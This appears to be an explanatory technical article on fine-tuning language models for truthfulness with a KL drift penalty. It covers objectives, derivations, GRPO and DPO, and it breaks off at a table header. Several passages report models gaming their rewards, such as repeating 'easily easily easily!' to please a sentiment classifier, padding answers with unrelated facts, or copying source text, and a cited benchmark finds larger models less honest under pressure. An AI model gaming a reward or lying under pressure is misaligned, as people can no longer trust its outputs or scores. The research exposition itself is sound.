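# Fine-tuning language models for truthfulness while keeping them close to the original model

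## Why train for truth and penalise change at the same time

Fine-tuning for truthfulness under a drift penalty trains an existing language model to make fewer false claims while otherwise changing it as little as possible. A truth classifier, meaning any system that gives a verdict or score on whether an output is true, evaluates the model's outputs, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model departs from the original. The mixing weight β sets how strongly this penalty counts relative to the truth score.

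Training with only the truth reward can raise the model's score in ways that make it a worse model. The penalty on change is meant to limit this, but by itself it would leave the model as it was, including its false claims.

### Probable text and true text

A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software then draws an answer from these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers first pre-train the model, adjusting it to give high probability to a vast body of human-written text. They do this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next.

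Pre-training encourages truth only indirectly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" (the answer is Paris). A model that outputs "idk, probably Paris?" almost every time is nearly always correct, but its loss is very high whenever the training text contains any other response. Suppose it gives the sentence "He was born in Paris" a probability of one in a million. Its loss on that sentence is then 13.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and places, including Antarctica, and gives the same sentence a probability of one in 200, for a loss of 5.3 nats. By the standard of pre-training the second model is much better, even though it will occasionally answer "Antarctica".

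The training text also contains falsehoods, and a model that imitates the text well reproduces them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) cite answers from GPT-3, a 2020 model, that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans use 10% of their brains. They argue that a larger model would not fix this, because such answers count as successes under the training objective. They call the argument speculative, and later results are mixed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount that scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from such misconceptions, first fell as models grew and then rose with still larger models.

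Cleaning the data would not be enough either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-fitted model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They argue that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as telling valid answers from invalid ones, and that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect the pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

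Further training can in principle remove false claims, provided that developers accept a model that answers less often and matches the statistics of its training text less closely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a database of questions and answers, connected to a calculator, would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions seem compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues don't count abstention.

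### Truthful, honest, calibrated

Truthfulness, honesty and calibration are different properties. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe, which for a model means anything it does not represent as true. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

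A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia is honest but not truthful if it outputs "Sydney". If it outputs "Canberra" only because the prompt led it to lie, it is truthful but not honest. If it outputs "Sydney, 60% sure", the answer is still false, but the model may be well calibrated, depending on whether about 60% of all the answers it gives at that confidence are right.

Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked each model neutral questions and treated the answer it gave consistently as its belief, then used a second prompt that pressured it to state something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). This result doesn't depend on whether language models really believe anything, since "belief" here means only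 a consistent answer in the absence of pressure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The literature doesn't use the word consistently, and *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) traces an older usage in which "honesty" means little more than accurate information.

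A classifier that checks claims against the world rewards truthfulness in the sense above. Evans and colleagues prefer this target partly because an evaluator can check it without deciding what a machine believes. Their other reason is that under a rule demanding only honesty, training that rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty would give the model an incentive to believe the falsehood. However, a reward for true claims is the same for a lucky guess as for knowledge, and by itself it gives the model no reason to express the right degree of confidence.

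### What a truth reward leaves out

Evans and colleagues note that a system that makes no statements is perfectly truthful by their definition, and conclude that developers must aim for truthfulness and usefulness together. Actual training runs tend to produce milder versions of this problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only for factual precision learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers, since one correct fact gets the same perfect score as fifty. If training also rewards detail, a model could still score well by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. That example is hypothetical, but the researchers saw something close to it in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were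 not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The output can also stop being language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories so that a sentiment classifier would rate the text as positive. Without a drift penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" whatever the story, and the classifier rated them 99.97% positive. Any learned classifier can go wrong on text unlike its training data, and training a model for a high score is an effective way to find such text. A fact-checker might not approve these particular strings, though, because they may contain no claim to check.

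Training a model on rewards can also weaken abilities that the rewards don't measure, including some that matter for truthfulness, such as calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint OpenAI's charts of this, attribute the good calibration of pre-trained models to the pre-training loss, from which later training may deviate.

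One remedy is to reward each quality separately. Chen and colleagues add terms for detail and for relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general score for answer quality, a reward for correct format and a penalty for length. This works for qualities that somebody thought of. The drift penalty is less precise but covers more. The original model already writes grammatically, keeps to the topic and does many other things that nobody has listed, and a large departure in any of them raises the penalty. Developers can use both methods, as Chen and colleagues do. However, the drift penalty also applies to every correction, because it does not distinguish good habits from bad ones. Moving probability away from a false answer raises the penalty as much as moving the same amount away from a true one.

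### Entropy, drift, and what counts as variation

The reference model is a frozen copy of the original, and developers measure drift from it. It may be fresh from pre-training or already trained to follow instructions. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The two models are identical when training starts.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a model answers a question with "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" half the time, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. If it answers "Paris" 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06 nats, and at 100% it is zero.

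Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of drift. It is the average, over the outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If the reference model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" 50% each, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the log-ratios are 0.59 for "Paris" and −1.61 for "Lyon". Their average, weighted 90 to 10, is 0.37 nats. If training had not changed the probabilities, the average would be zero.

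The penalty also discourages a model from answering every question with "I don't know". If the reference model gives that answer to some question 1% of the time, a policy that always gives it diverges from the reference by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on that question. Whether this outweighs the gain in truthfulness depends on β, the penalty's weight.

Both measures usually apply to strings of text, so they don't separate differences in wording from differences in claims, a distinction that matters a good deal for truth. "Paris", "He was born in Paris" and "Ma's birthplace is Paris" all make the same claim, while "Paris", "Lyon" and "Antarctica" make three different ones. If a model chooses evenly among ten different sentences, the entropy over sentences is 2.3 nats whatever they mean. If all ten place Ma's birth in Paris, the entropy over claims is zero. If five name Paris and the other five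 each name a different city, the entropy over claims is 1.5 nats, and the model is wrong half the time.

Separating the two kinds of variation requires grouping outputs by meaning. To estimate a model's confidence in an answer, Tian and colleagues draw 20 answers to a question and group equivalent ones, either by comparing the words or by asking another language model whether the answers mean the same thing. They use the size of the largest group as the confidence. Variation in claims is not always a sign of ignorance, because a request to name a cellist has many true answers and a model can vary among them without making a mistake.

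### Two lines of work that met

The drift penalty is older than the effort to train for truth. Jaques and colleagues used KL control in 2017 to fine-tune models that generate sequences, with rewards drawn from music theory. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to large pre-trained language models two years later. They asked people to pick the best of four outputs, trained a reward model on the choices, and then trained GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the drift. They used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story-continuation tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style.

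"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a summarisation experiment that is an early example of a trade-off between truth and other qualities. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The fine-tuned model came to copy whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In the paper's own check of 30 texts of each kind, its summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, against 6 of each for the original model. Training penalised change from the original model throughout, but the model still learned to copy as an easy way to be accurate, which suggests that a moderate amount of drift is enough for a large change in behaviour.

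A programming mistake in the same project showed that keeping a model close to ordinary language does not protect against a wrong reward. The mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty term, but in a way that still held the model to natural language. Overnight, the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that raters had marked lowest.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues argued for truth as a goal in its own right. They proposed that AI systems should meet a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system of its time could feasibly have recognised as such. Their initial proposals for training included imitating texts curated for accuracy or annotated with judgements of truth, retrieving facts from reliable sources, and reinforcement learning in which people carefully evaluate whether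 each statement is true, using clear criteria. They acknowledged that a person may mark a complex false statement as true, and that the model would then learn from the mistake.

An OpenAI researcher took up the programme in a post titled *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (LMs are language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). The researcher cites WebGPT, a model that consults the web, as an early attempt, and says truthful models should also be useful for a wide range of tasks and competitive with the best systems of their time. The provisional target was for 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use not to be negligent falsehoods. In 2023 Tian and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with automatic truth scores and used those scores to train Llama models, with the same kind of KL penalty in the objective that Ziegler and colleagues had used.

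## The combined objective and the outputs it aims for

Training for truth under a drift penalty maximises a single quantity, the average truth reward minus β times the drift:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π || π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The truth reward is r(x,y), and E stands for its average over the training prompts and the policy's outputs for them. If the reward is 1 for a true output and 0 for a false one, the first term is the share of outputs that are true. β then sets how much that share must rise to offset each nat of drift from the reference model. At β = 0.5, one nat of drift cancels out a rise of 50 percentage points.

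The formula can also be used for goals other than truth. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a KL penalty of this kind was still the most popular way of limiting changes to the model as of 2026, usually alongside a reward model that predicts human preferences. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces that reward model with a truth classifier, a second language model that compares the whole output with documents from the web. The classifier gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

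### Writing the trade-off with one weight or two

Another natural way to write the trade-off is as a weighted sum, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ·truth − (1−λ)·drift

Dividing this by λ gives truth − ((1−λ)/λ)·drift. The division rescales every policy's score by the same positive factor, so the two forms have the same best policy when β = (1−λ)/λ, or equivalently λ = 1/(1+β). For example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and λ = 2/3 to β = 0.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues used β = 0.001 for the larger of their two models, which is a λ of about 0.999. At λ = 0 the reward drops out, and no finite β has the same effect.

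λ = 0.5 looks like an even balance between truth and fidelity, but this is misleading because the two terms have different units. If a true output earned 10 points instead of 1, β would have to be ten times as large to keep the same optimum, since only the ratio of reward to β matters. Adding a constant to the reward of every output for a prompt makes no difference either, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove. Rewards of 1 and 0 thus have the same optimum as rewards of 0 and −1.

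### Deriving the target distribution

If the policy can be any probability distribution, the objective has an exact solution, and we can solve for each prompt separately. Rafailov and colleagues give the following derivation.

1. KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the policy's outputs, so both terms are averages over the same outputs. The policy should maximise the average of r(x,y) − β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].
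2. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β.
3. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can go inside the first logarithm. The quantity to minimise is now the average of ln[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β))].
4. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all the possible outputs do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the target distribution: π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
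5. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π || π*) − ln Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of the same proof and points out that the result was already familiar from work that treats control as statistical inference.

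The target probability of each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, any policy's score is β·ln Z(x) minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the target.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" and the reference model has only three possible outputs: "Paris" with probability 0.30, "He was born in Paris" with probability 0.10, and "Lyon" with probability 0.60. The reward is 1 for the true outputs and 0 for "Lyon", and β is 0.5.

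The factor exp(r/β) is e², or about 7.39, for a true output and 1 for the false one. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60. Dividing by their sum, 3.56, gives target probabilities of about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. The table compares the target with the reference model and with two policies that never give the false answer.

| Policy | "Paris" | "He was born in Paris" | "Lyon" | Average reward | Drift (nats) | Objective |
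|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Target distribution | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| True answers only, in the original ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Always "Paris" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

At this β, the best policy still answers "Lyon" about one time in six. Eliminating those answers would add 0.17 to the average reward but increase drift by 0.52 nats, which lowers the score by 0.26 at β = 0.5. The policy that always answers "Paris" is perfectly truthful but scores no better than the untrained model, because it drops the other true wording as well as "Lyon".

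Without the penalty, the last two policies would be equally good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that reward maximisation alone gives no reason to preserve a model's spread of outputs. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces it every time. With a yes/no reward, many outputs share the highest reward, so any division of the probability among them is optimal. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps these outputs in the same proportions as the reference model.

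### The log-odds of truth rise by 1/β

The two true wordings began at a ratio of 3 to 1 and still have that ratio in the target. This follows from a rule that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state for any two outputs. When we divide one target probability by another, Z(x) cancels, and what is left is

ln[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = ln[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β

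If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays as it was, whatever the value of β.

For a yes/no reward, the same reasoning applies to true and false outputs as groups. The target multiplies the probability of every true output by exp(1/β)/Z(x) and that of every false one by 1/Z(x). The odds of a true output (the total probability of true outputs divided by that of false ones) therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β), and the log-odds rise by 1/β. In the example, the odds start at 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by exp(1/β) = 7.39 gives 4.93, which is a probability of 0.83. This increase doesn't depend on how many true wordings there are or how the probability is divided among them.

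The increase in log-odds is the same for every prompt, but the resulting probability of truth depends on the reference model's probability of truth for that prompt. A lower β means a larger increase.

"True" here means "accepted by the classifier", which can include abstention. Chen, Asai and colleagues give a reward of 1 to an explicit expression of uncertainty as well as to a correct answer, so the target multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. At a very low β, nearly all the probability goes to correct answers and abstentions, with about 97% going to the correct answer. If the reference model is instead right only 0.1% of the time and abstains 1% of the time, about 91% goes to abstention. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the trained models abstained mostly on questions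 they would otherwise have got wrong. The paper's explanation, which fits these examples, is that the least disruptive way to earn the reward is to keep the correct answers where the model is confident and express uncertainty elsewhere.

### Conditioning the reference model on truth

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence through exp(r/β), and the target is the posterior. Their example is a reward for inoffensive text, but the same argument applies to a reward for truthful text.

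Let p(true|y) be the probability that output y is true, according to the classifier. Take the logarithm of this probability as the reward and set β to 1. Then exp(r/β) is simply p(true|y), and the target becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·p(true|y) / Z(x)

This is Bayes' rule. Z(x) is now the probability that a random output from the reference model is true, and the target is the reference model conditioned on truth. If the classifier gives the two Paris answers a 90% chance of being true and "Lyon" a 20% chance, multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.27, 0.09 and 0.12. Dividing these by their sum, 0.48, gives conditioned probabilities of 0.56, 0.19 and 0.25. If the classifier instead gives the Paris answers 100% and "Lyon" 0%, the conditioned probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, as in the third row of the table.

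A developer could get the same distribution without any training by drawing outputs from the reference model and keeping each one with probability p(true|y). Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the posterior. Filtering requires running the classifier at every use and is slow when the reference model is rarely right, whereas fine-tuning does most of the computation in advance.

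The ordinary 1-or-0 reward has a similar interpretation. Subtracting 1 from both rewards leaves the target unchanged and makes exp(r/β) equal to 1 for a true output and exp(−1/β) for a false one. At β = 0.5, the second value is 0.135, so the target is the distribution we would get by filtering the original model's outputs to keep every true one and 13.5% of the false ones. As β approaches zero, the share of false outputs that pass the filter also approaches zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty similarly, with a strong penalty producing only a modest update on the evidence.

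Conditioning selects among the outputs the reference model already produces without correcting them, so it can change the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. Suppose each claim in an answer has an independent 95% chance of being true, and an answer counts as true only if all its claims are. A one-claim answer is then true 95% of the time, and a twenty-claim answer 36% of the time. Conditioning on truth therefore makes the short answer more than 2.5 times as likely as before, relative to the long one. If answers get shorter under truth rewards, training has not necessarily failed, because a correctly computed target can favor shorter answers.

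Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian reading mainly because it separates choosing a target from getting a model to match it. They admit that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say that it does not explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift.

### How GRPO pursues the target

The target π* is hard to reach even though its formula is known. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and there are far too many to enumerate. Because text consists of discrete tokens, an algorithm also cannot pass a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's weights) back through the sampling step. On-policy methods instead draw outputs from the policy, score them and adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the exact gradient of the objective is also,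 up to a constant factor, the gradient that reduces the policy's KL divergence from the target. A method that estimates this gradient accurately therefore moves the policy towards π* without computing it.

Much of the earlier work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at each token and trains an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict future reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid training this network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the policy and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token in the output. GRPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers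 the probability of those with a negative one.

If three of eight outputs are true, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each true output then has an advantage of +1.29, and each false one has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight are true or all eight are false, every advantage is zero, and the group affects training only through the drift penalty. Because advantages depend on comparisons within the group, developers often use many more samples per prompt than with other methods, according to the 2025 version of Lambert's book. The "DeepSeekMath" experiments used 64 outputs per question and a β of 0.04.

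GRPO limits how far the model changes by subtracting β times the estimated KL divergence from the reference model, as in the objective, and by clipping each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its value when the outputs were drawn, moving it further in the same direction brings no further benefit. Clipping keeps each step small but does not keep the policy close to the original model, since many small steps can add up to a large change.

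Some details of the algorithm, such as dividing by the standard deviation, change the objective itself. If 40% of the outputs are true, the standard deviation is 0.49, and dividing by it increases the reward gap between a true and a false output from 1 to about 2. A β of 0.5 then acts like a β of roughly 0.24. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would have no effect under GRPO, because the standard deviation would grow tenfold too. The 1/β rule is therefore only a rough guide to GRPO's target, and the discrepancy varies from prompt to prompt.

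The choice of reference model matters too. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round. If every round reached its target with the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) would apply once per round, so three rounds at β = 0.6 would give the same result as one round at β = 0.2. Total drift from the original model would keep growing even though the penalty looked strong in each round. GRPO training also does not always include a drift penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the KL term and keeps the clipping.

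Chen, Asai and colleagues keep the KL term when they use GRPO with their truth classifier. They train models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and set β to 0.003 for the smaller one.

### How DPO pursues it

DPO (direct preference optimization) uses the formula for the target in reverse. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x)

Any policy that gives some probability to every output is therefore the optimum for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which assumes that a rater prefers one output to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in reward matters, and ln Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. For each pair of a preferred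 output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the training loss is

−ln σ(β·ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β·ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

DPO lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts the policy most on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model and no new outputs during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty is implicit because the reference model appears inside the loss. In training for truthfulness, each pair consists of a more accurate answer and a less accurate one. Tian and colleagues trained for factuality this way.

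The equivalence with the original objective depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which does not suit a yes/no truth label very well. Under that assumption, a reward gap of 1 means the true output is preferred 73% of the time, since σ(1) is 0.73. If the labels favoured the true output at that rate, the loss would be lowest when the log-ratios differ by 1/β, which agrees with the log-odds rule. But a truth classifier would normally favour the true output every time. The loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the log-ratios becomes, so β no longer fixes a finite target, and how far the policy goes depends on when training stops.

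The loss also constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the two outputs in a pair. Suppose the pair in the Yo-Yo Ma example is "Paris" and "Lyon". If "Paris" fell from 0.30 to 0.15 and "Lyon" fell from 0.60 to 0.04, the log-ratios would differ by 2.0, as the target requires at β = 0.5. The remaining 0.81 of the probability could be on anything, including other false answers. As a remedy, Lambert describes adding a term to the loss that rewards a high absolute probability for the preferred output.

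Chen, Asai and colleagues compared DPO with on-policy training, using the share of supported claims in an answer as the truth score for both. For DPO, they drew eight answers per prompt from the original model and paired those with the largest difference in accuracy, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. DPO lowered the share of false claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, while on-policy training lowered it to 40.6%. They attribute DPO's smaller improvement to its pairs, which came from the original model. Even the preferred answers contained errors, and these stayed in the data as the policy improved. The two runs may have drifted by different amounts, so the comparison does not show which method improves truthfulness more for the same drift. The researchers did not try DPO with their yes/no reward because, for many prompts, all the answers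 got the same score and gave no pairs.

### Why training may stop short of the target

The target was derived as if the policy could be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so a change that makes one answer more accurate can also change many others. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the target. In that case, the best available policy is a compromise across prompts.

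A target may be hard to find even if the model can represent it. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single peak as a function of the output probabilities, but its relation to the model's weights is less simple. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, caution that an optimum among distributions need not correspond to any one set of weights, and that gradient-based training might not find it even if it does. Their warning concerns the equilibrium of a training game between two models, but the point also holds for a single policy.

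In on-policy training, the model also learns only from the outputs it samples. A true answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 6% of groups of 64 samples and in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Even if the target distribution puts most of its probability on that answer, training cannot reward it until it is sampled.

Rafailov and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortfall. They trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the source of reward, and plotted average reward against drift for 22 training runs. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself. The target has, by construction, the highest average reward that any policy can achieve at its level of drift, so the PPO runs must have missed it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* ranked on-policy training above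 DPO, but it used a different on-policy algorithm and much newer models, so neither result settles which approach comes closer to the target in general.

Developers may also choose to end training early. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their benchmarks of general ability. At their β of 0.001, the log-odds of an accepted output are 1,000 nats higher in the target than in the reference model, so the target should contain practically no outputs that the classifier rejects. Yet their larger model gave wrong answers to 27.6% of short factual questions, down from 60.6%, although it was free to abstain. Classifier errors and differences between training and test questions could explain some of these wrong answers. But the model was probably also far from its target when training ended, and β was probably only one of several things that determined how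 far it had moved.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training when the drift reaches a chosen limit. Lambert reports research in which on-policy training tended to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. A small measured drift is therefore weak evidence that the penalty kept the model close.

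## What the drift penalty measures and what it leaves free

People usually add a drift penalty to preserve the original model's behaviour. In the strictest sense, a policy preserves behaviour on a set of prompts if it gives every output the same probability as the reference model does, for every prompt in the set. KL divergence is zero exactly when this holds. Training for truth has to change these probabilities wherever the reference model makes false claims, so in practice it matters how much behaviour can change while the drift is small but not zero.

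### How much a small KL guarantees

For a given prompt, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the policy and the reference model can differ in their probability of producing an output with a particular property. The difference is at most √(KL/2) for any property that an output either has or lacks, such as containing working code or naming Paris. This limit is 10 percentage points at a drift of 0.02 nats and 50 points at 0.5 nats. From 2 nats upwards it is 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules out any difference.

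The guarantee is weak for rare outputs. If the reference model gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of its answers to some question and the policy gives it in 1%, the drift can be as small as 0.014 nats, even though the advice is ten times as common. The objective also averages drift over prompts. A policy that drifts by 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and on no others, has an average drift of only 0.005 nats. So a small average means that typical outputs for typical training prompts have changed little, but some of the changes could still be important, because KL does not depend on what an output means.

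### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty in the objective is reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), which averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference model's outputs and inverts the ratio inside the logarithm. The table gives both, in nats, for a prompt with only two possible answers, "Paris" and "Lyon".

| Reference model (Paris / Lyon) | Policy (Paris / Lyon) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
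|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | infinite | 0.69 |

Reverse KL penalizes a policy for often giving answers that the reference model rarely gives, while forward KL penalizes it for dropping answers that the reference model often gives. Under reverse KL, a policy can therefore eliminate a false answer for a finite penalty, which is at least 0.69 nats if the reference model gave the answer half the time and at least 2.3 nats if it gave it 90% of the time. Under forward KL, the penalty for completely eliminating any answer is infinite, even if the answer is false.

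A paper from the company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), works out what this means for the best policy. Let q be the reference model's probability of a correct answer, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With reverse KL, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β, as before. With forward KL, the best policy's probability of a correct answer is

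[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, where q is 0.4 and β is 0.5, this gives 0.76, compared with 0.83 under reverse KL. The gap matters more at low β. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives a false answer about 0.007% of the time under reverse KL and about 6% of the time under forward KL. For small β, the error rate under forward KL is roughly β(1 − q), so halving β only about halves the errors. Under either penalty, the best policy keeps the original proportions among the true answers, though actual training can lose variety.

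### How drift adds up over an answer

Because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its log-ratio is the sum of theirs. This gives

KL(π || π_ref) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|x, y₍<t₎) || π_ref(·|x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

where y₍<t₎ is the text before token t and the average is over text that the policy writes. In words, the drift of a whole answer is the sum of the expected drifts at each token.

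A policy can reverse an answer with little drift by changing the probabilities of a single token. Suppose the reference model answers a health question with "Yes" or "No" equally often and then explains its answer. A policy that starts with "No" 99% of the time, but continues from either word just as the reference model would, has a drift of 0.64 nats however long the explanation is. A slight change of style that adds 0.05 nats at every token produces a drift of 10 nats over 200 tokens. The penalty can therefore be much larger for a change in tone than for a change of conclusion. If a model already gives the true answer some of the time, training can move it toward either the true answer or a false one with little penalty.

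Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on a reward for human preferences. They got their best results at a drift of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. Over a 200-token answer, that adds up to about 10 to 24 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything about the answer as a whole.

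### Estimating drift, and getting the gradient wrong

Training programs can't sum over every possible output, so they estimate drift from the tokens the policy samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common estimators, K1 and K3. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, then K1 is −ln r and K3 is r − 1 − ln r.

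In the earlier example, where training moves "Paris" and "Lyon" from 50% each to 90% and 10%, K1 is the log-ratio and averages 0.37 nats. K3 is 0.14 for "Paris" and 2.39 for "Lyon", which gives the same average. K3 is never negative and generally varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it.

However, training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Adjusting the policy's weights changes the average estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate for each output, and it changes how often the policy produces that output. The gradient includes only the second effect when the program subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO does, and only the first when it adds the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does. For K1 the first effect averages out to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but only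 adds noise in the loss.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training in the experiments |
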